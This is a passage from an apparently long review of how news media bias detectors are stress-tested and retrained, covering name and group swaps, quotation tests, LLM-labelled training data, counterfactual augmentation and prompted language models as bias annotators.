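| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 7.2 |
| Functionality: "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional" | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 30.0 |
| Invariance: another place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Invariance: another person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 2.4 |
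| Directional: an added insult | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 13.2 |

Google's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 for over a third of the tweets when testers added an insult to them. RoBERTa did better than the commercial systems on most tests, but its ordinary scores did not reveal some of its faults. It correctly classified 93.9% of the film-review sentences containing a negation, yet failed 30.2% of cases like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

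All three commercial systems passed a simple fairness test by rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the systems could still be unfair, just not enough to fail such an easy test. A BERT model failed it by rating every sentence negative when the identity word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian".

CheckList also helps people find faults. In a two-hour experiment, 18 people tested a BERT model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those working without CheckList found 2.2 significant bugs on average. Those given its list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given its templates found 6.2, so most of the benefit came from knowing what to test.

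Language models seem to have fewer problems with sentiment. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) edited 50 inputs for each of several capabilities. Depending on the capability, GPT-4o passed 84–88% of the cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 74–90%. Their accuracy on unedited text was 86–94%.

### Removing the names

Wessel and Horych tested whether a RoBERTa detector relies on named entities (the names of people, places and organisations). They trained it on part of BABE and scored it on separate sentences with and without the names. The macro F1 was 0.82 with names and 0.79 without. They conclude that the detector depends on names to some extent but can also find bias without them.

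They call this a minimum functionality test, but it works more like an invariance test, because it compares two versions of the same texts and assumes that the correct labels stay the same. That assumption is sometimes false. If a columnist compares a minister to Stalin, for example, the name itself makes the sentence biased.

The change in F1 also does not measure how often names affected the output. Suppose the detector made 15 more errors on 500 test sentences without the names, a drop of three points in accuracy. Removing the names might have made 20 correct answers wrong and 5 wrong answers correct, or the counts might have been 60 and 45. It would have changed 25 outputs in the first case and 105 in the second. The drop would be harder to distinguish from chance in the second case (p = 0.17, compared with 0.004), despite the heavier reliance on names, because the gains and losses mostly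 cancel out.

Removing names can also leave a sentence incomplete. A fragment such as "accused of lying to" is hard to classify whether or not the detector relies on names. Wessel and Horych could have checked for this by removing the same number of ordinary words from each sentence instead. If F1 again fell by 0.03, the original drop would not be evidence that the detector relies on names in particular.

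A stronger test would change only the names in each sentence, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did with toxicity classifiers. A tester could put the names of several hundred politicians from different parties into the same news sentences, half of them neutral, and count how often the label changes. The tester could also swap "Tuesday" for "Thursday" in those sentences to see how often the label changes after an edit that clearly should not matter.

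### Swapping the group

For the invariance test, Wessel and Horych wrote two biased and two neutral templates for each of seven categories. For gender, one biased template is "[Gender] are too emotional to handle high-pressure jobs", and one neutral template is "[Gender] can excel in a variety of professions". They filled each template with terms for three groups, with help from a language model. This produced 1,900 sentences, half of them biased.

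| Category | F1 for the whole category | Lowest-scoring group | Highest-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.67 | Skilled trades, 0.64 | Services, 0.70 |
| Gender | 0.70 | Male, 0.68 | Female, 0.75 |
| Disability | 0.84 | Sensory, 0.77 | Mental and neurodevelopmental, 0.86 |
| Religion | 0.86 | Atheism, 0.80 | Christianity and Islam, 0.89 |
| Political affiliation | 0.86 | Right-wing, 0.80 | Left-wing, 0.91 |
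| Politicians' names | 0.92 | Socialists, 0.89 | Conservatives, 0.97 |
| Origin | 0.98 | European, 0.94 | Asian, 1.00 |

Non-binary terms scored 0.69, almost the same as male ones. Wessel and Horych take the differences within categories as evidence that the detector relies on spurious cues.

This inference is partly sound. The groups in a category share the same templates, so a detector that ignored the group term would score them all the same. The unequal scores mean that some terms changed the output.

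But the scores do not establish a prejudice about any group. If the 1,900 sentences were spread evenly, each group had about 90, and the gap between male and female terms is about six sentences. Each term appears in four sentences, so two awkward terms could account for most of the gap. The scores for political terms follow no consistent pattern either, since right-wing labels scored lowest in their category but conservative politicians scored highest in theirs.

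F1 also does not show whether the detector missed insults to right-wing people or flagged neutral statements about them, errors that have opposite political consequences.

Some swaps also make a sentence harder to understand. One biased template accuses the followers of a religion of being intolerant of other faiths, and a neutral one calls the religion a central institution for its followers. Both make less sense with "atheism", which is not a faith and has no such institution. This may be why atheism scored lowest in its category. Wessel and Horych acknowledge that grammar and context limited what they could write.

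### What four templates can show

The large differences between categories, from 0.67 for occupation to 0.98 for origin, probably reflect the templates more than the groups. If a detector misses one of a category's two biased templates for every term and gets the other three templates right, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Its F1 for the biased class is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67, which is the score for occupation. One of the biased occupation templates calls the members of an occupation "the pillars of our society's well-being", and a detector could easily mistake such mild praise for neutral text. Wessel and Horych accept that some sentences are harder than others, but point out that this does not affect comparisons within a category.

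Within a category, the wording can still determine which group seems worse off. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on seven published templates, such as "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]". They then reworded the templates in 40 ways that kept the meaning, for example "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". The gender bias result changed in 13 of the 40 versions. A significant difference between male and female sentences disappeared in nine, appeared in three and reversed in one. The news bias test used four templates per category, so a few changes of phrasing might have put male terms ahead of female ones there too.

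Many of the templates are also unlike the sentences in BABE. For example, "[Gender] are better at math and science than others" states a stereotype in plain words, so a detector of lexical bias might reasonably not flag it. A low score on such sentences can therefore mean that the test and the detector measure different kinds of bias.

### Equal scores can hide changed outputs

An invariance test should count how often a swap changes the output. This is the flip rate, which *FairMask* (2021) treats as a measure of fairness to individuals and keeps separate from comparisons between groups. Group F1 scores cannot replace it, because errors in different sentences can produce the same total. In this invented example, a detector classifies eight sentences, first with "men" and then with "women":

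| Sentence | Correct label | Output with "men" | Output with "women" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased | Biased | Neutral |
| 2 | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| 3 | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| 4 | Biased | Neutral | Biased |
| 5 | Neutral | Neutral | Biased |
| 6 | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| 7 | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| 8 | Neutral | Biased | Neutral |

For each group, the detector correctly flags three biased sentences, misses one and wrongly flags one neutral sentence, so its F1 is 0.75 for both. But the output flips in sentences 1, 4, 5 and 8, so half of the decisions depend on the group, which comparing F1 scores would not reveal.

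A gap in accuracy only sets a minimum for the flip rate. Each flip changes the number of correct answers by one, so if a detector is right on 80% of sentences with one term and 91% with another, its output must flip on at least 11% of them and could flip on many more.

Scores can also become equal because the detector has got worse. In *LLM-based Adversarial Dataset Augmentation for Automatic Media Bias Detection*, Wessel (2025) retrained the detector and ran the same test, and the male, female and non-binary scores became equal at 0.54.

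Conversely, a model can treat groups unequally even when replacing the actor never changes its label. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested models that sort reports of political violence into categories such as battles and violence against civilians. In 45 Cameroonian cases, replacing the actor, for example changing "Police" to "Unidentified Armed Group", never changed the label given by one model, AfroConfliBERT. But on real reports from Cameroon, the same model's false positive rate for violence against civilians was 8.4 percentage points higher when the actor was a state force. The model may have reacted to other differences between reports about soldiers and reports about rebels, not to the actor's name. Also, with only 45 cases, the true rate of label changes could be as high as about 8%.

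Muki and Owolabi also made neutral edits, to measure how often a model changes its label after an edit that should not matter. Llama 3.2, a small language model, changed its label after 11.1% of the actor swaps and after 4 of the 15 neutral edits (26.7%). The sample of neutral edits is small, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the model was more sensitive to the actor than to any other change. Wessel and Horych have no such baseline for their group terms.

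A stronger group-term test would need far more sentences that differ in wording. Röttger and colleagues used 460 templates for most of HateCheck, compared with 28 here, and their annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels (Fleiss' kappa was 0.93). Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, argue that templates limit a test's variety, so they had a language model edit real test examples instead. For classification tasks, four people checked whether each edited text was fluent and then labelled it without seeing the original label. The researchers dropped texts whose label was unclear, then counted how often a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When a detector has two labels and an edit preserves the correct one, that count gives the flip rate.

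For news bias, this would mean taking a few hundred sentences from newspapers, swapping the group terms, and having annotators confirm that the label still holds. The results should report separate flip rates for biased and neutral sentences, because a group term that triggers false alarms does different harm from one that hides real bias. The margin of error should reflect the number of original sentences, since adding more terms to the same four templates doesn't test other wordings. Repeating the test with reworded sentences would also help. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of how language models rate places, tried four variants of its template and found that neither of its two models seemed less biased under the original wording than under the others.

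### Biased statements in quotation marks

News reports are full of other people's opinions, and a detector of the reporter's own slant should not blame the reporter for them. For their directional test, Wessel and Horych took 50 biased and 50 unbiased statements and put each in quotation marks after a phrase such as "Some say" or "Critics argue". They count all the quoted versions as unbiased. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of flagged sentences:

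| | Plain statement | Quoted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Biased statements | 41 of 50 flagged (82% correct) | 26 of 50 flagged (48% correct) |
| Unbiased statements | 4 of 50 flagged (92% correct) | 1 of 50 flagged (98% correct) |

They conclude that the detector cannot tell when a statement is in quotation marks, which is a stronger claim than the results support. The detector does respond to the quotation marks or the introductory phrase, but often not enough to change its classification. If quoting had made no difference, it would have flagged 41 of the quoted biased statements, for an accuracy of 18%. It flagged 15 fewer, which is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.02, however much the two sets of flagged statements overlap).

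The detector flagged only one unbiased quotation. If quotation marks or phrases like "Critics argue" set it off, it would have flagged many more, so its other flags must come mainly from what the quotations contain.

The study's best-supported conclusion is the weaker claim that the detector often flags a loaded statement even when the sentence attributes it to someone else. The plain and quoted versions differ in little besides the attribution, and the effect is large. Its exact size is uncertain because, with 50 statements, the 95% confidence interval around 48% runs from about 35% to 61%.

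The 26 flags may not all be errors. One of the quoted sentences is "It is claimed 'immigrants often bring crime to our cities'", which does not say who claims it. A reporter can use such a phrase to spread an accusation while appearing neutral. Wessel and Horych acknowledge that sentences with quotations are sometimes biased, and their group-term test counts a similar sentence as biased: "Studies suggest a higher likelihood of criminal behavior among individuals from [Origin]". Both sentences link outsiders to crime and attribute the claim to unnamed sources, but a detector that flags both is marked wrong on the first and right on the second.

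The correct label also depends on which kind of bias the detector is meant to find. Suppose an article reports that critics called a reform a "disastrous failure" and leaves out everyone who supported it. The loaded words belong to the critics, so the sentence has no lexical bias. The article's choice of facts still slants it, which Fan and colleagues call informational bias. If BABE's annotators labelled some sentences of this kind as biased, the detector may have learned from those labels to flag quotations. Its training data would then need new labels.

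### Whether other detectors do the same

Wessel and Horych tested only one kind of model, trained on one dataset, and report no margins of error. They argue that the choice of model makes little difference to performance in media bias detection, but models with similar overall scores can make different errors, as Ghosh's two BABE detectors did in their false alarms. The scores for names and group terms might therefore be quite different with another detector, or even with the same one after retraining.

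The quotation result has more support from other studies. In the CheckList test where the author disagrees with "some people", the commercial sentiment systems failed 45–68% of cases. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech detectors on replies that repeat a hateful claim to reject it. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of them (±7.5 points) and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% (±5). Across these replies and similar replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of those where it had failed to recognise that the writer was only mentioning the harmful words, and 4.5% of those where it had recognised this. The correct label is much clearer for these replies than for Wessel and Horych's quotations, because the writers openly reject what they repeat.

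How often a detector fails depends heavily on the test sentences. Perspective flagged 84% of the HateCheck sentences that quote hate to condemn it, but only 20% of the expert-written replies in the study by Gligorić and colleagues. HateCheck's sentences are mostly short and contain crude insults, whereas the experts' replies give reasons. Template sentences may therefore overstate how often a detector fails on ordinary writing, and the 48% figure may likewise be a poor guide to how a news bias detector handles real quotations.

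Parry-Jones's study of Welsh political coverage provides some evidence from real news. It used a different BABE-trained detector, which cannot tell whether a party is the target of loaded language or the speaker. If Plaid Cymru criticises a "devastating" policy, the detector may flag the sentence even though it is not biased against Plaid Cymru. The language model in the study's second stage classified 33.4% of the flagged mentions as containing no bias against the party in question. Some of those mentions were probably slanted against another party, so not all of them involve a party's own words.

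A stronger quotation test would include quoted sentences that should still count as biased. Wessel and Horych's set has none, so a detector that passed everything in quotation marks would get all the quoted sentences right. A tester could write several versions of each statement:

- "The reform was a disastrous failure", in the reporter's own voice;
- "Senator Brandt said the reform was 'a disastrous failure'", with a named speaker and a neutral verb;
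- "Senator Brandt finally admitted that the reform was 'a disastrous failure'", where the reporter's wording presents the criticism as true;
- "Some say the reform was 'a disastrous failure'", with no named speaker.

Annotators who did not know the intended answers would label every version, and they might well disagree about "some say". The most informative comparison is between "said" and "finally admitted", because both versions have the same speaker and quotation. A detector that flags both or neither has failed to detect the reporter's slant.

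## Two attempts to train a sturdier news bias detector

After their stress tests, Wessel and Horych each worked on a new detector. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, trained one on a large set of sentences labelled by language models. They mainly wanted to avoid paying experts, but they also tested the detector on edited sentences. Wessel kept BABE's expert labels and added copies of its sentences with names and group terms swapped, so that a detector would learn to ignore those words.

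### Three language models as annotators

Horych and colleagues first compared 13 language models on BABE's training sentences. GPT-4 agreed best with the experts, with an MCC of 0.83 in its best setting, but using it to label tens of thousands of sentences would have cost too much. The team instead chose three small open models (Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B), whose MCCs were between 0.61 and 0.63. Each prompt contained the new sentence and up to eight similar sentences from BABE, with the experts' labels and GPT-4's explanations of them. Each new sentence received the label that most of the three models chose.

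The new sentences came from outlets that two rating services had placed in the same political group, out of five ranging from left to right. Only about 10% of sentences in ordinary news are biased, so the researchers used an existing detector to pick a sample in which about half looked biased. The language models labelled 64,712 sentences, and the researchers discarded some so that each political group was half biased and half neutral. The resulting dataset, Anno-lexical, has 48,330 sentences.

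This balancing removes any link between an outlet's leaning and the label, but not the link between a name and the label. Suppose left-wing outlets mock an invented politician, Harlow, and right-wing outlets gush about Harlow, so that 70 of every 100 sentences about Harlow are biased in each group. A sentence that mentions Harlow still has more than double the odds of being biased.

Taking a majority vote also helped only slightly. Precision and recall on BABE's test set imply that Llama 2, the best of the three models, mislabelled about 19% of the sentences and the vote about 18%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have mislabelled about 11%. Some of the shared errors may be due to doubtful expert labels. But if two of the models make the same mistake, such as treating "illegal" as slanted wherever it appears, the vote passes it on to the training data.

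### Similar scores, different errors

The researchers trained RoBERTa on about 34,000 sentences from Anno-lexical and compared it with a RoBERTa trained on BABE's roughly 3,000 training sentences. They also trained a third on a subset of Anno-lexical as small as BABE. They tested all three on BABE's test set and on BASIL, the collection of 300 articles in which Fan and colleagues had marked lexical and informational bias. They counted only lexical bias as bias.

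| Training labels | BABE precision | BABE recall | BABE MCC | BASIL precision | BASIL recall | BASIL MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 3,000 sentences | 0.916 | 0.772 | 0.678 | 0.169 | 0.384 | 0.174 |
| Language models, 34,000 | 0.875 | 0.814 | 0.662 | 0.171 | 0.502 | 0.205 |
| Language models, 3,000 | 0.829 | 0.859 | 0.638 | 0.136 | 0.696 | 0.201 |

The human-labelled detector and the large model-labelled one are almost equally accurate on BABE. Out of 1,000 test sentences, the first got about 833 right and the second 831. Horych and colleagues trained each detector only once, and another run could easily reverse which one scores higher.

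The detectors make different mistakes, though. Of the 441 neutral sentences in BABE's test set, the human-labelled detector wrongly flagged about 40 (9%) and the model-labelled one about 65 (15%). The detector trained on the small selection from Anno-lexical wrongly flagged about 22%. In ordinary news, perhaps 100 sentences in 1,000 are biased. At that rate, for every 1,000 sentences, the large model-labelled detector would find about four more biased sentences than the human-labelled one and raise about 50 more false alarms.

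For both main detectors, five out of six flags on BASIL were wrong. Horych and colleagues blame this partly on the labels, because both detectors often flagged informational bias, which counted as neutral. BASIL's annotators had also agreed very little about lexical bias.

The model-labelled detector has the higher MCC on BASIL, but it also makes more errors (misses plus false alarms). The researchers cite McNemar's test as confirmation that it did better, but that test compares how many errors the detectors make. For every truly biased sentence, a detector with precision P and recall R makes 1 + R/P − 2R errors. That comes to 2.93 for the model-labelled detector and 2.50 for the human-labelled one, or 17% more errors. The model-labelled detector's MCC is higher because it finds half of the biased sentences instead of 38%. Which detector is better on BASIL depends on how much a missed sentence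 matters compared with a false alarm.

### The edit tests

The researchers then wrote five tests in the style of CheckList. The table gives the share of cases each detector passed.

| Test | Human-labelled | Model-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Short neutral sentences from fact-checking datasets should pass as neutral | 0.951 | 0.964 |
| Replacing a place with another should not change the label | 0.984 | 0.971 |
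| Replacing a name with a pronoun should not change the label | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Replacing one minority with another should not change the label | 0.895 | 0.852 |
| Inserting loaded words should change "neutral" to "biased" | 0.413 | 0.664 |

Most swaps of names and places didn't change the label. The pronoun test replaced names with pronouns, so that "Despite Portman's insistence" became "Despite her insistence". It is a better check on names than Wessel and Horych's earlier test, which deleted them, because the sentence stays complete. Only about 3% of the pronoun edits changed the output of the detector trained on human labels, so names seem to matter much less in a full sentence than the scores for "Donald Trump" and "Hillary Clinton" on their own suggested. However, the test compares only labels, and a few famous names could have large effects that don't show up in the average.

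Swapping minority group terms changed the output more often, in 10.5% of cases for the human-labelled detector and 14.8% for the other. The published example replaces "Buddha" with "Christ" in "For some people, Buddha holds immense significance", which follows one of Wessel and Horych's templates. Such a short sentence contains few other words for a detector to use, so the higher rate may be due to the sentences as much as the group terms.

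The results of the loaded-word test are harder to reconcile with Wessel and Horych's suspicion that their detector relied too much on rare, emotionally charged words. The human-labelled detector, also a RoBERTa trained on BABE, failed to flag 59% of the neutral sentences into which the researchers had inserted biased adjectives and adverbs. A detector that merely spotted loaded words would have caught nearly all of them.

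Both findings can be true. The LIME scores came only from sentences labelled biased, where a loaded word usually has other slanted wording around it. In an otherwise neutral sentence, the same word might raise the probability of bias from 0.1 to 0.4, a large increase but not enough to pass the test. Comparing probabilities before and after the insertion would show how often this happened.

Some of the failures may also be reasonable. One edited sentence reads "The EU has shockingly secured up to outrageous 400 million doses" of a vaccine, which even a biased reporter would not write. An emotional adjective also doesn't always make a sentence slanted. For example, "a terrible earthquake" is ordinary reporting. The test counts every insertion as changing the label, but annotators would probably reject some of the new labels.

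### Sensitivity against stability

The model-labelled detector caught two thirds of the insertions, but it was less stable under all three kinds of swap and raised more false alarms on BABE. It might just flag sentences more easily overall, as if it had a lower threshold. However, it wrongly flagged slightly fewer of the fact-checking sentences than the human-labelled detector did, which is evidence against that explanation. Repeating the loaded-word test with both detectors set to the same false positive rate would settle the question.

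Training a classifier to be stable can make it less sensitive to changes in meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, showed this on MNLI's sentence pairs. They trained BERT while randomly replacing words with near synonyms and keeping the labels. A program that searched for damaging synonyms could change BERT's output on 37% of the pairs before this training and 11% after it. They also tested replacing a word with its opposite, which should usually change the label. A program searching for such edits could find one that left BERT's output unchanged for 57% of the pairs before the training and 63% after it. For RoBERTa, this figure rose from 56% to 67%. BERT's accuracy on unedited pairs stayed at about 84%, so an ordinary test would not have shown the change.

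They explain this by the way such training measures similarity. It teaches the model to treat texts that look alike in the same way, but a sentence with one word reversed can look more like the original than a sentence with several synonyms does. Their remedy adds a term to the training loss:

α·d(x, x_s) + β·max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

Here x is the original text, x_s is a copy with words replaced by synonyms, x_a is a copy with a word replaced by its opposite, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The first term pulls the synonym copy towards the original, and the second pushes the opposite copy away until its distance from the original is at least m. The weights α and β set how much each term counts. After this training, BERT's failure rates were 27% for synonyms and 35% for opposites, both lower than after ordinary training.

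Sensitivity and stability can therefore improve together if the training data contain both kinds of edit. For a news bias detector, the data could include sentences with the politician changed and the label kept, and sentences in which an editor has toned down the loaded words and changed the label to neutral.

### BiasAdapt

Wessel's method, BiasAdapt, uses only swaps that are supposed to keep the label. Wessel used GPT-3.5 to find words in BABE from six categories, such as gender, religion and politicians' names, and to suggest replacements from an opposing group, so "Christian" might become "Muslim". Wessel settled on three altered copies per sentence, because more would have made the detector more likely to memorise the sentences. This added 10,986 sentences, each with its original's label, to the original 3,673. GPT-3.5 identified 1,469 gender words and 1,232 politicians' names, but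 only 97 words for religion and 35 for occupations.

In principle, the swaps stop a detector from treating one politician differently from another, but they do not make politicians' names neutral. Suppose 80 of 100 sentences about Harlow are biased, compared with 50 of 100 about Brandt. Adding a copy of every sentence with the two names exchanged gives each politician 200 sentences, 130 of them biased. A detector trained on these sentences cannot use the choice between the two names to predict bias, but it can still learn that either name is a sign of bias, since 65% of the sentences about each politician are biased. It would then pass every test that swaps the two names and still lean towards flagging bland sentences about both.

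Wessel trained RoBERTa with and without the extra sentences and compared the two versions on the template sentences from the earlier group-term test. The table shows the average F1 for each category and the gap between that category's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups.

| Category | Average F1, BABE only | Average F1, with swaps | Gap, BABE only | Gap, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
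| Political affiliation | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Politicians' names | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Occupation | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Religion | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Origin | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Wessel uses the variance between groups as the main measure of reliance on spurious cues. This variance fell in the first four categories. In the other two, religion and origin, it was unchanged after rounding, but the gaps widened slightly.

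Political affiliation is the clearest success. The F1 for right-wing terms rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and the scores for left-wing and centrist terms also rose, so the groups' scores became more equal without any of them falling. Scores for occupations became more even too, although GPT-3.5 had found only 35 occupation words in BABE. Swapping so few words can hardly explain much of that change, so some of the other changes may also come from retraining the model rather than from the swaps.

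### Consistent and wrong

With the swaps, the detector's average score fell from 0.71 to 0.54, which is close to chance because half of the test sentences are biased. All three gender groups scored 0.54, so by Wessel's measure the detector had almost stopped relying on gender cues, but random guessing would also give the groups similar scores.

Suppose a detector correctly flags "[Gender] are too emotional to handle high-pressure jobs" and correctly passes "[Gender] can excel in a variety of professions", but gets the other two of the four gender templates wrong, whatever word fills the gap. Its F1 is 0.50 for every group, so its variance is zero. Because no swap changes its output, it passes the invariance test despite misjudging half of the sentences.

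A single template can also cause a drop about as large as the one from 0.71 to 0.54. If a detector that already misses one biased template starts flagging a neutral one, its F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.50. The drop may therefore reflect how the detector handles one or two sentences more than how it handles gender in general.

A stricter score would count a case as passed only if the detector is right both before and after the swap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, use this rule to test language models that choose the better of two answers, because they argue that a consistently wrong judge is no more useful than an unstable one. They measure Pr[f(x) = f(x′) = y], while an ordinary invariance test measures Pr[f(x) = f(x′)]. The invented gender detector scores 100% on the ordinary test and 50% on the strict one. The swap tests on the Anno-lexical detector only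 check whether the label changes, so it may also have passed some cases by being wrong both times.

Wessel tested both detectors only on the templates. Testing them on real news sentences, and on sentences with inserted loaded words, would show whether BiasAdapt also made the detector less sensitive to slanted wording.

### Whether a swap keeps the label

BiasAdapt avoids relabelling by assuming that a swapped sentence is exactly as biased as the original. In Wessel's counterexample, "She is caring and nurturing" repeats a stereotype about women, whereas "He is caring and nurturing" goes against one about men. If annotators marked the first sentence biased because of the stereotype, its copy gets the same label even though the reason no longer applies. Garg and colleagues found the same asymmetry in insults such as "That's so gay".

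Wessel argues that most swaps are safer. For instance, replacing "he" with "she" in "He lacks the toughness for leadership" is supposed to keep the gender bias intact. Whether it does depends on what the detector looks for. If it looks for lexical bias, both versions contain the same harsh judgement and deserve the same label. If it looks for stereotypes, only the version about a woman repeats a familiar one.

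BABE's experts labelled slanted wording, but the gender templates mostly state stereotypes. BiasAdapt's swaps may therefore be fairly safe for the training data and still not prepare a detector for this test. Wessel suspects that gender bias depends more on implicit associations than political bias does, and that the original detector may have used those associations as a helpful shortcut. That is possible, but few sentences in BABE, which consists of news on controversial topics, are likely to resemble "She is caring and nurturing".

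A more common problem may be copies that make no sense. If GPT-3.5 changes "he" to "she" in a sentence about a named man, the loaded words remain but the sentence becomes confusing. Wessel looked through some of the copies and found a few wrongly identified keywords and unsuitable replacements. Annotators could label a few hundred copies without seeing the originals, and the share of changed labels would show how far the assumption holds. Wessel recommends this kind of check, particularly for gender.

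### Later attempts

Horych and colleagues suggested removing or randomising names before language models label the sentences. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) tried something similar on a related task, detecting evasive answers in political interviews. A RoBERTa model trained on the original text had a macro F1 of 0.585, compared with 0.570 and 0.566 for two versions with people's names masked. Masking might still help on interviews with other politicians, where the names from the training data would no longer be a guide, but the study did not test this.

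*HierBias* adds Anno-lexical to BABE and classifies each sentence together with its neighbours. Its MCC on BABE was 0.723 with Anno-lexical and 0.698 without it. BABE consists of individually picked sentences, and the paper does not explain where their neighbours came from. The scores are also hard to compare with those of other studies. *HierBias* reports an F1 of 0.831 for Bias-Detector on BABE, whereas Ghosh and colleagues had reported 0.926 and Ghosh later found 0.852. On BASIL, *HierBias* reports an MCC of 0.641, three times that of the Anno-lexical detector, probably because the two studies treated BASIL's labels differently. The extra data may also have introduced the instability that Horych and colleagues found, but *HierBias* includes no edit tests that would show this.

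Chen and colleagues trained detectors to attend to the words that BABE's experts had marked. They did this by adding a second loss, weighted by one half, to the usual one. The second loss is the mean of (aᵢ − rᵢ)² over the words, where aᵢ is the attention a word receives, scaled from 0 to 1, and rᵢ is 1 if the experts marked the word and 0 if they did not. Their best model, a large version of RoBERTa, reached a macro F1 of 0.863 this way. A detector could still attend to the right words and react to the wrong ones, and the researchers did not check for this by swapping names or groups.

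Another approach, invariant risk minimisation, needs no edits. It uses training data from several sources and penalises a classifier if the rule that works best differs from one source to another. This discourages the classifier from relying on a cue that predicts the label well in one source and badly in the next. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested the method on three text datasets, with three kinds of spurious correlation in each. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data, but raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the cue pointed to the wrong label in the test data.

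None of the nine experiments involved news bias, but Anno-lexical's five political groups could serve as the sources. Invariant training would help with a politician whom only one side's outlets cover in slanted language, but not with Harlow, whose name is associated with biased wording equally strongly on the left and the right.

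## Large language models asked to find bias and toxicity

Horych and colleagues had language models label sentences, then trained a detector on the labels. Many researchers now skip the detector. They give a general-purpose model a text and a question, such as whether a comment is toxic, and use its answer as the label. Without a training set for the task, the model cannot learn from badly collected sentences to associate the politician Harlow with the label "biased". But it can still react to the wrong words, because it can pick up cues in other ways.

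### How cues reach a prompted model

Prompting, unlike training, does not change a model's weights. The model receives an instruction, the text to classify and sometimes a few labelled examples. Its answer depends on all of these and on what it learned earlier.

Most of that earlier learning comes from pretraining on huge amounts of text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) point out in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* that if articles about a far-right party often mention discrimination, a model will associate the two. The party's name may then influence how the model labels a statement that doesn't discriminate against anyone.

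Prompts can leave undefined what the model is supposed to detect. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to label BBC and Guardian articles about two wars "Left", "Right" or "Centre". They didn't define these labels, so each model applied its own definitions. DeepSeek's labels consistently leaned towards "Left", while Gemini's stayed closer to "Centre". Without a shared definition, nobody can say which model was wrong, or whether an article about civilian deaths got its label because of its wording, its subject or its newspaper.

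Examples in the prompt can add a spurious correlation. Suppose a prompt contains eight labelled sentences, and only the four biased ones mention Harlow. Either the name or the wording would explain the labels, just as either shape or position separated the stars from the moons in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. A capable model will probably rely on the wording, but the examples don't rule out relying on the name.

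Perturbation tests work the same way on prompted models as on trained ones. The tester can also keep the text fixed and edit the prompt.

### Passages that exploit mental shortcuts

*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six recent models on cognitive bias triggers, which are passages that exploit a mental shortcut people use to judge information. Single words cannot settle whether a passage is a trigger. For example, authority bias is the tendency to accept a claim because an expert makes it. Reporters often quote experts, so under the codebook, annotators count a quotation as a trigger only if the expert's credentials take the place of evidence. They may have to read the whole article to decide.

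Two trained annotators marked nine kinds of trigger in 50 English news articles, and Fettach then reviewed every label. Before the review, the annotators agreed on whether an article contained a given trigger with an average kappa of 0.53, and the passages they marked overlapped with an F1 of 0.50.

The models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4. Each received a one-line definition of every trigger, along with zero, three or ten annotated articles. With ten articles, the models scored an F1 of 0.64 to 0.69 for naming the triggers in an article, compared with 0.75 for one annotator measured against the other. They were much worse at pointing to the right passages, where the best model scored 0.22 and the annotators scored 0.50 against each other.

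The models' average F1 for detection was 0.89 for illusory truth, where repetition makes a claim more believable, and 0.34 for the bandwagon effect, an appeal to what most people think. The high score means little because illusory truth occurs in 45 of the 50 articles, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 2 × 45/(2 × 45 + 5) = 0.95. For authority bias, which occurs in 19 articles, the models' average was 0.55, the same as that program would score.

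The models over-predicted the three triggers with the most recognisable cues. Fettach and De Bie looked at the passages that models had marked for these triggers but no annotator had marked for anything, and counted how many contained the cue.

| Trigger and its cue | Articles with the trigger | Articles the models flagged (average) | Cue in wrongly marked passages | Cue in random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
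| Negativity bias: negative words | 23 | 39 | 59% | 20% |
| Authority bias: experts, studies, institutions | 19 | 30 | 59% | 26% |
| Declinism (an idealised past): references to the past | 6 | 10.5 | 35% | 11% |

For these three triggers, only 9% of the passages the models marked matched the annotators' passages, compared with 27% for the other six. Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to the cue rather than to what makes a passage manipulative.

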